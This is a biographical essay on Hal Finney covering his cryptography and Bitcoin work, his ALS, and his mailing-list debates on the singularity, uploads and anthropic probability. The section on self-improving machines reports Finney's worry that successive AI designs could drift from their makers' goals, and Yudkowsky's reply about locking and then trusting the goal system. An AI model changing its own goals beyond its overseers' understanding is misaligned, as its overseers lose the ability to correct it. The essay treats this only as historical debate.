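# Hal Finney on uploads, the singularity and AI

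## Who Hal Finney was and where he wrote

Hal Finney (1956–2014) was an American programmer who helped write the email encryption program PGP and received the first Bitcoin transaction. From the early 1990s he also took part in online discussions about artificial intelligence, copying human minds into computers, and what would happen to people once something more intelligent existed. He wrote about these subjects in mailing-list messages, blog posts and comments, many of them replies to other people. He published no book on them and never set out his views in one place.

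### Cryptography and digital money

Finney earned an engineering degree from the California Institute of Technology in 1979 and then worked for a company that made video games, including Astroblast and Space Attack, according to the New York Times obituary of August 2014. In 1991 he began volunteering on Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which let people encrypt messages so that only the intended recipient could read them. Federal prosecutors investigated Philip Zimmermann, PGP's original author, under the laws against exporting military-grade encryption, and Finney kept his role quiet to avoid becoming a target too. Zimmermann later said that, as a result, Finney didn't get proper credit for some of PGP's important innovations. The investigation ended in 1996 without charges. PGP became a company, and Finney, one of its first employees, worked there until he retired in 2011.

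He was also an early member of the cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers who wanted to use cryptography to protect private life from governments and corporations. In 1992 he told them that the work was about "making Big Brother obsolete". In *Bitcoin and Me* (2013), Finney recalled running the first cryptographically based anonymous remailer, a server that forwards email while hiding who sent it. The Nakamoto Institute's *Hal Finney* page also lists two pieces from 1993 on digital money, one about digital cash and privacy and one about detecting double spending. Double spending is the basic problem with digital money, because a coin that consists only of data is easy to copy and its owner can try to pay two people with it.

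Eleven years later, Finney made his own attempt at a digital token that could circulate. On 15 August 2004, in *RPOW* (2004), he invited the members of a mailing list to try his server for "reusable proofs of work".

A proof of work is a piece of data that takes a computer a long time to find and almost no time to check. Finney used a kind called hashcash, which Adam Back had invented. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits with no visible pattern. The task is to find a text whose hash begins with N zeros. Each bit has an even chance of being zero, so any one text succeeds with probability 1/2^N. There is no known shortcut, so finding one takes about 2^N tries on average, which is about a million for 20 zeros and a billion for 30. Checking the answer means running the hash once and counting the zeros.

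Such a token is evidence of effort only if it can't be copied without limit. In *RPOW Theory*, his technical explanation of the system, Finney gave the example of a 36-zero token, which took his laptop about a day to find. A spammer who attached that token to a million emails would have done less than a tenth of a second of computing for each. Hashcash users therefore wrote the intended use into the text before hashing it (for email, the recipient's address), and recipients kept a list of the tokens they had recently accepted. This stopped the cheating, but it also meant that the recipient couldn't use the token to pay anyone else.

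Finney's server let people pass a token's value from one person to another, although each token could be used only once. Suppose Alice makes a 30-zero token and sends it to the server. The server rejects the token if it has received it before. Otherwise, it records the token and returns a new one of equal value, with a digital signature that only the server's secret key can produce. Alice gives this new token to Bob, who immediately exchanges it at the server. If the exchange goes through, he knows that Alice's token was genuine and unspent, and that her copy is now worthless. Users could also split and merge tokens as long as the total value stayed the same, with a token of N zeros counting as 2^N. Two tokens of 24 zeros each could therefore be exchanged for one of 25.

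The server was the obvious weak point. Signing a 36-zero token took it no longer than signing a 20-zero one, so a dishonest operator could have created high-value tokens at will. *Reusable Proofs of Work* describes how Finney addressed this. He ran the program on an IBM 4758, a high-security computer on a card, with a secret key that never leaves the card. The card used that key to sign a statement of what software it was running, including the software's hash. Finney published the source code, and anyone could read it for back doors, build the program from it, and compare the hashes, so people did not have to trust the operator, even when the operator was Finney. They still had to trust IBM's hardware, and the system depended on one machine. Finney warned in his announcement that reloading the server might invalidate every existing token. RPOW never became widely used, and he eventually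 closed it.

Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, announced it in late 2008. Bitcoin replaced the single server with a network of computers that jointly keep the record of transactions, and proof of work protects that record against tampering. Most cryptographers on the mailing list were skeptical. Finney, writing on 7 November in the thread *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (2008), called Bitcoin "a very promising idea" and recalled that he had never expected Wikipedia to work either. Nakamoto announced the first version of the software in *Bitcoin v0.1 released* in January 2009. Finney downloaded it at once, and within days Nakamoto sent him ten coins as a test. Finney always denied being Nakamoto, and did so again to the reporter who visited him for the Forbes article *Nakamoto's Neighbor* in 2014.

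On 10 January 2009, in the release thread *Bitcoin v0.1 released*, Finney (2009) offered what he called an amusing thought experiment. If Bitcoin became the dominant payment system in the world, all the coins together should be worth as much as all the world's wealth. Estimates put household wealth at $100 trillion to $300 trillion, so with roughly 20 million coins, each would be worth between $5 million and $15 million; Finney said about $10 million. Making a coin at the time cost a few cents of computing, so the payoff would be something like 100 million to 1. Finney wrote that success on that scale might be very unlikely, but he asked whether the odds against it were really 100 million to 1.

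This is an expected-value argument. A bet is worth taking, on average, when the chance of winning multiplied by the prize exceeds the stake. With a stake of ten cents and a prize of $10 million, the break-even chance is one in 100 million. The premise about total wealth is far too generous, since people hold much of their wealth in houses, land and companies and would keep doing so whatever they used for payments. But the argument still works if that premise is badly wrong, because even if each coin were worth a hundredth as much, $100,000, the break-even chance would be only one in a million.

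Finney asked whether the doubters' implied probability of Bitcoin's success was believable, but he gave no estimate of his own, which would have been a stronger and riskier claim. He also didn't act as if he had found an exceptional bet. In *Bitcoin and Me* he recalled mining several blocks, each of which earned new coins, and then turning the program off because it made his computer run hot and the fan noise bothered him. He next heard of Bitcoin in late 2010 and was surprised to find that the coins had a price.

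In a follow-up two weeks later, on 24 January 2009, Finney considered a critic's worry that criminals would use networks of hijacked computers to earn coins. He expected owners to guard their machines more carefully once idle computers could earn money, and thought the hijackers might respond by stealing only a tenth of a machine's capacity so that nobody noticed. He stopped there, remarking that this sort of thinking "quickly degenerates into unreliable speculation". Although he was willing to take a very small probability seriously, he was wary of long chains of guesses about how people would react.

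### Two mailing lists and two blogs

Most of Finney's writing about minds and machines appeared in four places, and several people turn up in all four.

The oldest is the Extropians list, which the Extropy Institute, a Californian organization devoted to overcoming human limits through technology, started in the 1990s. In Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, Giulio Prisco, who joined in that decade, remembered Finney as a frequent participant in discussions of life extension, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, uploading and cryptography. Members included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. A programmer who built *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counted about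 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years.

The list at first had a policy of near-secrecy about its archives, and Finney regretted in 2006 that much of the early discussion had disappeared as a result. The archives Prisco points to start in 1996, but Hanson, in *Conspiracy theory up close personal*, remembered Finney as a sharp contributor in the early 1990s, so some of his earliest thinking may well be gone. The list later took the name extropy-chat.

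In these discussions, an **upload**, or brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. A model could reproduce everything a person says and does while people still disagreed about whether it was conscious or was the same person. Prisco, as enthusiasts often do, describes uploading as the transfer of human consciousness out of the biological brain, which assumes the hardest part, that the model would be conscious and would be the same person. **De novo AI** is artificial intelligence that engineers design or train from scratch, without copying a brain. Uploads and de novo AI might arrive at different times and have very different minds, because an upload would start with a person's memories and attachments and a de novo AI need not have any. The **singularity** is mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's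 name for the change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Either uploads or de novo AI might lead to it. The term does not specify how fast the change would come or whether it would be good.

The second list, which came to be known as the everything-list, was smaller and more abstract. On 15 January 1998 Wei Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai was a cryptographer who had proposed a digital currency, b-money, and he and Finney had met and corresponded at length. His opening questions included how to assign probabilities to the universe one might be in, and whether one should expect a universe to contain many observers before having looked at it. He suggested some papers as a starting point, including Bostrom's on the Doomsday argument, which tries to draw conclusions about humanity's future from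 one's own place in the order of births. Finney was active on this list too, and it drew him into questions of probability that bear directly on uploads, since one could copy a mind in a computer.

Overcoming Bias, a group blog, began in November 2006. It was about how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite habits such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. A notice of 23 November, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), named Finney among the founders along with Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter McCluskey, and described the blog as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the blog's *About* page, a few dozen people wrote for it, though most posts came from Hanson and Yudkowsky. Finney wrote for it from its first days. The index in the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* entry lists his "Quiz: Fox or Hedgehog?" under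 21 November 2006. The post discusses how the psychologist Philip Tetlock sorted political forecasters by their style of thinking. Hanson counted 33 posts by Finney between 2006 and 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky also held their long debate on AI on the blog in late 2008.

In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community site on the same themes, and used his old Overcoming Bias posts as its first content, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong. Finney followed him there and, according to Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 1*, wrote a few hundred comments but only one full post, which was for many years the site's most upvoted.

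### "Dying Outside"

Finney had taken up distance running and was training for a marathon when his speech began to slur and his hands weakened. In August 2009 doctors diagnosed him with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that carry signals from the brain to the muscles and usually kills within two to five years. He announced the diagnosis on LessWrong on 5 October.

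In *Dying Outside*, Finney (2009) treated his ALS diagnosis partly as a decision about whether to use a ventilator. ALS normally leaves thinking and the senses intact. Patients die when their breathing fails, and a ventilator can prevent that, in principle indefinitely, but over 90 percent decline one. Finney granted that they had practical reasons, above all the burden on caregivers, but thought much of the reluctance came from wrongly assuming that life on a machine would be miserable. He said that most people who live that way call it acceptable or good, though he noted a possible selection effect, since the people answering are the ones who chose to live. He hoped to choose the ventilator, keep reading and writing to people, and perhaps program from inside an immobile body. He wrote that this would be "a life very much worth living."

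The essay does not mention uploading, and reading it as an argument for uploading would be a stretch. It does show that he put much more weight on a working mind and a channel to the outside world than on the rest of the body. The blog post *Hal Finney is brave very brave* (2009) quotes from a comment in which he listed things he would now get to do for the first time, such as steering a computer with his eyes, and said he was looking forward to some of them.

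Much of this had come true by March 2013. He was almost completely paralyzed, breathed through a tube, and spoke through a synthesizer. He could still write code with an eye tracker, at perhaps a fiftieth of his old speed. He was working on a way to protect Bitcoin wallets with the security features of modern processors, the same family of techniques he had used for RPOW.

Finney had arranged more than twenty years earlier for the Alcor Life Extension Foundation to preserve him by cryonics, the storage of people at very low temperature after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Alcor's *Case Summary* quotes him saying in 2009 that he had always considered cryonics "a long shot", and was surprised at how much it reassured him once he was ill. He had asked for life support to end when he could no longer communicate, and he died in Arizona on 28 August 2014. Max More, a founder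 of the Extropy Institute who by then ran Alcor, told the Extropians list the same day in *Hal Finney cryopreserved* (More, 2014). Finney became Alcor's 128th patient. Its staff replaced his blood with a fluid that prevents ice from forming and began cooling his body to −196 °C, Alcor's storage temperature.

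## On the Extropians list in the 1990s: when the singularity might come and whether it could be understood

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the Extropians list for help with a standard letter that would introduce outsiders to the singularity. His working title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough." Finney went through Yudkowsky's outline point by point on 30 November. He remarked that some people on the list used "singularity" to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, while others meant something like an event horizon, a point in history after which things become so different that people from before it can't comprehend them.

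On the second meaning, Finney thought humanity was arguably already in the middle of a singularity. People from only a few thousand years ago would find most of what we do incomprehensible, and the "comprehension horizon" would keep shrinking as progress sped up. On this view, incomprehension is a matter of degree. But he also wrote that nobody could know whether people after the singularity would lead more meaningful lives. Two years later he tried to work out what could be known.

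### Insects and posthumans

Comparisons with animals were common in this debate. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He added that science-fiction writers were running into "an opaque wall across the future." In a harsher version of the comparison, posthumans, beings with far more than human abilities, will be as far above humans as humans are above insects, and people should expect to understand nothing about them, just as insects understand nothing about people.

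Finney criticized this analogy on 21 July 1998. He wrote that insects probably don't understand anything and may be no more conscious than an industrial robot, so their failure to understand humans in particular tells us little. To make the analogy work, one would have to pick something insects can do and then check whether that ability fails when they deal with humans.

Finney's candidate was modelling the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators, and responds to hunger and tiredness. It may do this by unthinking instinct, but those instincts still amount to a model of itself and its surroundings. The fair test is whether that model predicts human behavior in its own terms, at the level of detail it has for everything else. Finney thought it did reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, and some people try to catch butterflies, so the prediction that a person is a possible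 threat is correct as far as it goes. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have lived alongside people for a very long time, often at people's expense, without understanding what people think about.

He concluded that humans might likewise draw some simple conclusions about how posthumans would behave, even if their mental life were far beyond what we can imagine. He pointed to Robin Hanson's reasoning from general principles of selection and evolution as a possible example. For instance, if many posthumans compete for limited resources, one might predict, without understanding their thoughts, that the kinds that reproduce fastest will become common.

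The distinction between predicting a mind and reproducing its reasoning is the part of this that holds up. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but can predict with some confidence who will win. People also have an advantage over insects here, because they can reason about constraints they have never met, such as limits on energy.

The analogy is weaker on why the insects' model works. Butterflies evolved in a world that already contained large, dangerous animals, and humans happened to resemble them. Our own evolution included nothing comparable to prepare us for posthumans. Finney's examples are also drawn from the survivors. A butterfly's instincts include nothing about pesticide or a farmer ploughing up the meadow, which matter much more to it than a child with a net. So an animal's model can be correct in its own terms and still leave out whatever decides whether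 the animal lives. A smarter party can also exploit a simple model, as people do when they bait a trap with the scent of a mate.

Hanson replied to Finney the same day. He called it a nice analysis but was more disturbed that humans have little use for ants and usually kill them when they can. He thought this was because we can't tell ants what we want. Ants could pick up the dust inside a chalked area, and if we could offer them a cup of syrup for doing it, we would love ants and their future would be assured. Software is usually much dumber than ants but has better prospects, because programmers can tell it what to do. People can take instructions about almost anything, so Hanson expected that if posthumans found us useless, it would be because we couldn't do the job, or couldn't do it as cheaply as a competitor.

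That question is separate from Finney's and arguably more important. Predicting that posthumans will hire whoever is cheapest would do little to reassure people who cost more than the machines.

### The argument over speed

The list returned to the subject in September. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one claim properly, so he had tried to focus on Vinge's version. He invited 34 people to comment, including Finney. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and a two-week open discussion on the Extropians list followed.

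Finney (1998) reposted his insect argument on the list on 7 September, and the same evening discussed Hanson's objections to Vinge on timing. Vinge had written that people were building devices that run simulations faster than biological brains can, and that the resulting speedup could look nearly vertical to humans. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as processors do. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while the processors involved, human brains, ran no faster. He added that computers had become enormously faster over the previous hundred years without much increase in the rate of progress.

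Finney replied that many things affect progress, and powerful computers could still make a difference alongside the others. He suspected a threshold below which simulation tools are too primitive to matter much. He also thought that raw speed was only part of the benefit, since simulations could be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a person can hold in mind. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion the year before by examining huge numbers of positions without making a mistake.

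He then proposed comparing the world's total computing power with its total brainpower. If computing power kept rising with both Moore's law (the regular doubling of what computers can do for a given price) and growth in the economy that buys them, computers would make up most of the combined total within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, and went on to exceed humanity's brainpower by factors of thousands, then millions, then billions, he thought it plausible that problem-solving ability would grow by a similar factor.

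Hanson told Finney that this might be a reasonable way to think about growth, but that even if every assumption were granted, it implied a doubling time of perhaps two years. He wasn't sure that was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

The arithmetic supports each of them on a different point. Once computers have caught up with brains, doubling every two years would make them about a thousand times more powerful in 20 years and a million times in 40, while Finney's billions would take 60. Such steady exponential growth wouldn't look like a vertical wall to anyone living through it. But it comes to about 41 percent a year, while the world economy has grown by about 3 or 4 percent a year in modern times, doubling roughly every two decades. If output followed computing power, the economy would grow more in one person's working life than in all of history so far.

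The weak point is whether output would follow, and Finney anticipated this. He wrote that economic growth might be the wrong measure, because existing equipment and ordinary human conservatism would hold growth back while new ideas came out of laboratories faster than society could absorb them. He called the result "social shear". Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, others would hang back, and still others would try to hold society together. He added that shear strain in engineering often ends in catastrophe. Hanson didn't think this was new. He said there have always been many more ideas than anyone can implement, and the rate at which people can absorb change has long limited growth.

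If Hanson was right about that, a large number of machine-made ideas would raise growth less than the computing figures imply. His point doesn't fully answer the worry about shear, though, because some members of a society could absorb change much faster than others even if there is a limit on how fast the whole society can.

The discussion did not settle what Vinge believed about speed. On 16 September Hanson posted a message in which Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that progress afterwards would be qualitatively less understandable than past advances. Vinge also ranked the possibilities as if he were betting, which he called foolish. His first choice was a very fast takeoff through many small linked computers. His second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex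 software. Hanson gave up trying to focus the debate, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Finney's insect argument does not refute Vinge's second claim, since "less understandable" still allows for a few simple predictions.

Finney had written on 12 September that he first met the idea in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, where a technology like telepathy appears to cause the singularity by binding people into a group mind, without advanced AI. He had noticed in 1996 that this fitted poorly with the Extropians, who were individualists and usually pictured enhanced individuals.

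### Better at what?

Yudkowsky expected most of the speed to come from feedback, with intelligent machines designing more intelligent machines. He wrote in his 1996 outline that computers double in power every two *subjective* years. If computers do the designing, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year because the designers now think twice as fast, and the third six months. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

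In his reply to the form letter, Finney had pointed out that engineers already needed fast computers to design faster ones. This feedback loop was the reason for the exponential growth that everyone could see, so its existence doesn't by itself show that growth will turn from exponential into explosive. He also noted that if everybody thought ten times as fast, progress would be ten times faster by the clock but would seem no faster to the people experiencing it.

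On 11 September 1998 Finney raised a more basic difficulty. If each machine in a chain designs a better one, what are they getting better at? If it were only designing the next machine, the improvement would be meaningless. IQ tests might work at first, but the machines would outgrow them and have to write tests for successors more intelligent than themselves. One could ask for a machine that solves in a day what now takes a week, but that measures speed, and Finney thought that more intelligent people also have a depth of understanding that others lack. He didn't see how anyone could evaluate an ability they couldn't understand.

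He also doubted that "self-improving" was the right word. If each machine designs a substantially different successor, the result is a series of new individuals, each poorly understood by its makers, and their goals could drift. He wrote that it would be a shame if one of them took up a hobby and devoted the skills of all the later machines to the superhuman equivalent of inventing anagrams.

Finney's last suggestion was that intelligence may be just search through a space of possible solutions, in which case a tenfold increase in computing power might bring only a modest improvement. If a problem offers ten choices at every step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times the computing. Hanson's doubling time would give a thousandfold increase in 20 years, enough to look three steps further ahead, and a millionfold increase in 40 years, enough for six. This suggestion conflicts with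 what Finney had told Hanson four days earlier, and he didn't say which of the two possibilities he found more likely. They differ in how well the machines' methods ignore bad options, and in the first post he had assumed methods as good as ours.

Yudkowsky answered Finney the next day. The AI he had in mind would redesign itself one module at a time, and each module would have a simple measure of success, such as speed, depth of search, or whether a new chess module beats Deep Blue. The AI as a whole could then be judged by how well it redesigns modules. He argued that a superior intelligence can judge itself and doesn't need outsiders to do it, just as Einstein didn't ask college dropouts to assess his cognitive abilities. He proposed preventing the AI from changing its own goal system at first, then relying on it not to make such dumb mistakes once it had passed human intelligence.

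The module-by-module answer deals with part of the problem, since engineers do improve large systems by testing pieces, but it doesn't show that better pieces add up to greater general intelligence. The answer on goals is weaker, because a machine that had come to value anagrams would not regard them as a mistake. Yudkowsky also suggested that quantum computers could in theory handle exponential search. For search with no structure to exploit, the known quantum method cuts N steps to roughly the square root of N. That is a large reduction, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

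### How to make an upload

Uploading could lead to a singularity without anyone having to design an intelligence, but Finney and others argued for years over whether it would come before AI designed from scratch. In 1996 he said it was very uncertain whether either would arrive within three decades. Uploading would need breakthroughs in a great many areas, and the research might put conscious beings through painful or horrifying experiences, an ethical problem that could slow it further.

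Finney described an "extended family" of duplicates of oneself, who would gradually diverge but still play together and hold reunions. Billy Brown, another list member, objected that copying a person would take very advanced nanotechnology, and that people with such technology could do better than duplicate themselves. Finney (1998) replied on 28 December that copying an upload does not require putting it back into a body, and should be much easier than making the upload in the first place, because by then the person is data. He suggested making the original scan with some kind of high-resolution MRI, or by freezing the person, slicing up the body, scanning each slice, and using software to simulate undoing the damage from freezing. Either method would need much more computing power than was feasible at the time, but perhaps no advanced nanotechnology.

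MRI was the more hopeful suggestion. Ordinary scanners resolve details of about a millimeter, while the connections between nerve cells are around a thousandth of that size, so a scanner would need about a billion times as many data points for the same volume. Slicing avoids this problem because a microscope can look at each slice directly, but it destroys the original. That was less of a drawback for someone like Finney, who had already arranged for cryonics, than for most people.

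Brown also assumed that anyone who could upload a mind could re-engineer it like other software, for example to control several bodies at once, but Finney disagreed. He wrote that uploading is in principle mechanical, because it means simulating a physical system in enough detail. He compared it to copying a Rembrandt, and re-engineering a mind to being Rembrandt. Re-engineering would require knowing what to change and how, and how brain activity is related to consciousness, which looked intractable to him. He thought access to uploads might help researchers learn this, but he expected it to take a long time even after nanotechnology arrived.

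The comparison makes copying sound easier than it is. Unlike a copied painting, which only has to look right, a copied brain has to run, so whoever builds it must know which details affect how it runs. Simulating every molecule would avoid the question, but it would take so much computing that scientists might well work out how the brain functions first. Finney's distinction still matters for forecasting, because early uploads would be people with ordinary human minds. Perhaps many copies of them would run fast, but they would not automatically be wiser than the originals.

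### Twenty years away

Finney distrusted predicted dates for all of this. In October 1997 Yudkowsky sent the list what he called his oddest calculation yet. He said that between 1980 and 1995 the estimated date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020, a year earlier for every year that passed. If that trend continued, the estimated date and the current date would meet twelve and a half years after 1995, so the singularity should occur in 2008.

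Finney replied on 5 October that, as far as he could see, the singularity stays about 20 to 30 years in the future, as AI had since the 1950s. He explained that people can guess what technology will do over ten years but have no idea what it will do beyond twenty, so they imagine wonders happening then. When *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, lunar bases and a crewed mission to Jupiter had seemed plausible for 2001.

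Yudkowsky told Finney that the film was wildly optimistic and not an extrapolation from past rates of progress. Finney replied the next day that extrapolation would have done no better. Anyone who had plotted the greatest distance or speed humans had reached, and extended the curve from about 1970, would have predicted people at Jupiter by 2000. In 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine had made a similar extrapolation and found that human speeds should become infinite in 1982.

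The old predictions Finney cited fit his rule only loosely. A 1966 Vinge story set intelligence enhancement in 1984, 18 years ahead. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030, so 22 to 42 years ahead. The rule explains why people keep saying "twenty years", but it doesn't show that they will always be wrong, because something can be called twenty years away for half a century and then arrive.

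In the same exchange, Finney said he expected computing to hit "a big wall" within ten years, because chipmakers couldn't keep shrinking silicon features when the voltage couldn't go below a certain level. He argued that growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S curve, as it had for the speed of sewing machines. For Moore's law to hold, the performance a given sum buys would have to double five times in the decade, a factor of 32, and he didn't think it would.

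Finney was partly right about the physics but wrong about the outcome. In the mid-2000s voltages largely stopped falling, and processor speeds leveled off at a few billion cycles a second. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on one chip, and computing kept getting cheaper. Yudkowsky had listed parallel processing as one way around such a limit, but Finney had dismissed it as irrelevant to the one he meant.

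In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) responded to an invitation at the start of 1999 to sketch the next few major technologies. He expected "neurohacking", whose first major use would be to remove evolved limits on mental energy, and riots over it. He also saw a serious danger that nanotechnology would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", and thought AI was the best hope of surviving it. One way or another, he wrote, it should all be over by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

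Finney answered the same invitation on 6 January. He wrote that nuclear fusion, AI and space colonization had all been twenty years away since the 1950s, while the Internet, which people had not anticipated, had transformed the world. He expected nanotechnology to keep running into problems and stay twenty years away, although the consensus in a forecasting game he followed was that it would arrive in the early 2020s. He expected AI to remain a future technology too. He was more optimistic about biotechnology, which seemed to be accelerating as computers had in the 1970s and might produce an unexpected breakthrough, such as a way to prevent aging. He mentioned an immortality pill by 2015, more as an illustration than a prediction.

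His doubts about nanotechnology went back to the form letter. The goal was an assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, which is very hard to build without already having one. It would contain millions of atoms, and he saw little progress since researchers had spelled out "IBM" with individual atoms a few years before. The early 2020s have passed without a general-purpose assembler, so his doubts were more accurate than the game's forecast.

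In October 2000 Brian Atkins, another list member, argued that nobody would be policing all the AIs that hackers and scientists would build within 20 years. Finney replied that superhuman AI could easily take longer, because nanotechnology might be late, computer speeds might level off, software had always improved slowly, and AI researchers had a record of over-optimism. Eugene Leitl told Finney the next day that he would be very surprised not to see primitive molecular circuitry within 20 years.

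Finney also argued that self-improvement couldn't take off until people had built a superhuman intelligence on their own. He reasoned that an IQ of 100 is evidently not enough to work out how to make AI, or we would have had it years ago. This argument is poor as it stands, because the people who work on AI are well above average, slow hardware may have held them back, and a machine as good as the best of them could help long before it surpassed them. But the forecast he drew from it was sensible. He expected AI capability to grow gradually, companies to put each improvement to work at once, and the public to debate the ethical and practical problems long before any superhuman AI appeared. If people came to fear the dangers more than they valued the opportunities, he thought governments might well restrict the research.

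Finney's 1999 forecast that AI would stay at the horizon was wrong. By 2026 general-purpose AI systems write software, hold long conversations and solve research problems in mathematics. His more careful statements have held up better. The 20 years he allowed in October 2000 ended without superhuman AI, and progress since then has largely reached the public through commercial products, as he expected. His ranking of the fields was wrong, however. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) still describes biotechnology as "emerging" as a general-purpose technology, and no pill prevents aging. The surprising progress was in AI, helped by the continued growth in computing that he had doubted in 1997 and used as a premise in 1998.

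## Probability when people are copied and when they disagree, 1998–2009

If uploads are as easy to copy as Finney expected, ordinary reasoning about probability becomes difficult to apply. Someone who tosses a coin normally expects to be one person afterward, whichever way it lands. If the toss determines how many copies of him there will be, it is not obvious what he should expect to see. From 1998 onward, Finney and other members of the everything-list argued about such cases and about related puzzles in which people draw conclusions from when and where they find themselves alive.

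### Doomsday and simulations

The doomsday argument starts from the number of people born so far, roughly 100 billion. In a simple version, the final total will be either 200 billion or, if humanity spreads through the galaxy, 200 trillion, and both seem equally likely at first. A person picked at random from everyone who ever lives has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is small, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance if it is large. People who regard themselves as random picks should therefore favor the small total by 1,000 to 1.

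Finney read about the argument in a book, *The End of the World*, and wrote to the Extropians list about it in December 1996. He suggested a hopeful future consistent with it, in which almost everyone is a "mental descendant" of somebody alive now or soon, with memories going back to the present. Copying could produce such a population. But the idea helps only if all those descendants count as the same few people. If one counts moments of experience instead, nearly all of them would still lie in the future, and finding oneself at the beginning would be as surprising as before.

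By August 1998 Finney had many times thought he had refuted the doomsday argument, only to decide that the problem was harder than it seemed. In his latest attempt, he argued that people alive when the argument first becomes known are special, like those alive at the discovery of fire, and so can't treat themselves as typical. Bostrom replied that this amounts to choosing a different reference class, the group from which one counts as a random pick. If that group is everyone who knows the argument, the conclusion is that few people will know it in the future, perhaps because there will be few people. Hanson's *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* makes the more basic objection that people should use everything they know, which usually includes things about themselves that imply they are not random picks.

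The simulation argument also depends on counting observers. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2001) argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations almost never run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He reasoned that if civilizations run many such simulations, simulated people will greatly outnumber the originals.

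Bostrom introduced the paper by asking readers whether they thought they were living in a simulation, and supposing that they didn't. Finney asked on 3 December whether this was jumping to conclusions, since he saw no evidence either way. Hanson had suggested that simulators would prefer interesting periods, so living in interesting times might be slight evidence for a simulation, but Finney thought people knew too little about their descendants' motives to say much more. In March he had written that the idea had a hopeful side, because if our descendants are simulating us, human history must last long enough for simulations to become common. Bostrom answered that simulations could be common even if few species survive, because each surviving civilization might run a vast number. The idea is then much less hopeful, since one survivor among a thousand doomed civilizations could account for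 nearly all the simulated people.

### How much an observer counts

Observer measure is the weight given to an observer, or to a single moment of experience, when working out what one should expect to experience. Finney had trouble with the idea at first. In January 1999 he wrote that he was rich by the standards of most people alive, but that he couldn't see what calling him a random selection from all of them would explain, since nobody can rerun the universe and draw someone else. Sampling moments seemed worse to him, because his consciousness would have to spend an instant in "Hal Finney, 1999" and then jump back to a slave in ancient Rome.

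He had accepted a version of it by July 2005. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) assumed that only information exists, and that universes, observers and moments of experience are patterns of information. The measure of a pattern is the fraction of all possible input strings that make a universal computer (one that can run any program) produce it. A given program of n bits appears at the start of 1/2^n of all random strings, so a pattern with a short program has far more measure than one with a long program. Making more copies of a pattern, even exact ones, raises its measure. Under the theory, one should expect to be a high-measure pattern and to experience high-measure futures. *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the theory, credits Dai with proposing it and says that Paul Christiano appears to have reinvented it in 2011.

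Finney said the rule connecting measure to experience was the less secure half. Taken literally, it suggests that you might be a table or the number 3. He proposed considering only patterns similar to us in nature and complexity, but that brings back Bostrom's question about the reference class, because somebody has to decide which patterns are similar enough.

The theory also implies that a large, slow brain has greater measure than a small, fast one. To pick out one brain's experience from a whole universe, a program has to specify where the brain is, and a shorter program can locate a larger, slower brain. Finney tentatively accepted this in 2005, and noted that uploading oneself into a very small, very fast computer might then be like taking a large chance of dying. It is hard to see what the upload would have lost, though. When Finney asked in 1999 what a change in measure would feel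 like, Dai told him that nobody can directly experience their own measure.

### Betting on being copied

Christopher Maloney, another member of the everything-list, revived one of Dai's puzzles in August 1999. You toss a fair coin and look at it, and if it lands heads, a machine duplicates you. What is the probability, after the copying, that you are someone who saw heads? If 100 people do this, about 50 will see heads and become 100 people, while the other 50 will see tails. Of the 150 people at the end, two-thirds remember heads. But before the copying each person had a 1/2 chance of having seen heads, and nobody's memory has changed since, which suggests the answer is still 1/2.

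Finney rejected the argument for 1/2 because it assumes that someone who saw heads is certain to be someone who remembers heads later. He thought this assumption came from ordinary life, where there are no copying machines. He then considered a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $15 on tails. The bet loses $2.50 on average if the probability of heads is 1/2, but gains $1.67 if the probability is 2/3. (The archive has removed the sender's name from Finney's message, but Maloney's reply quotes it with the signature "Hal".)

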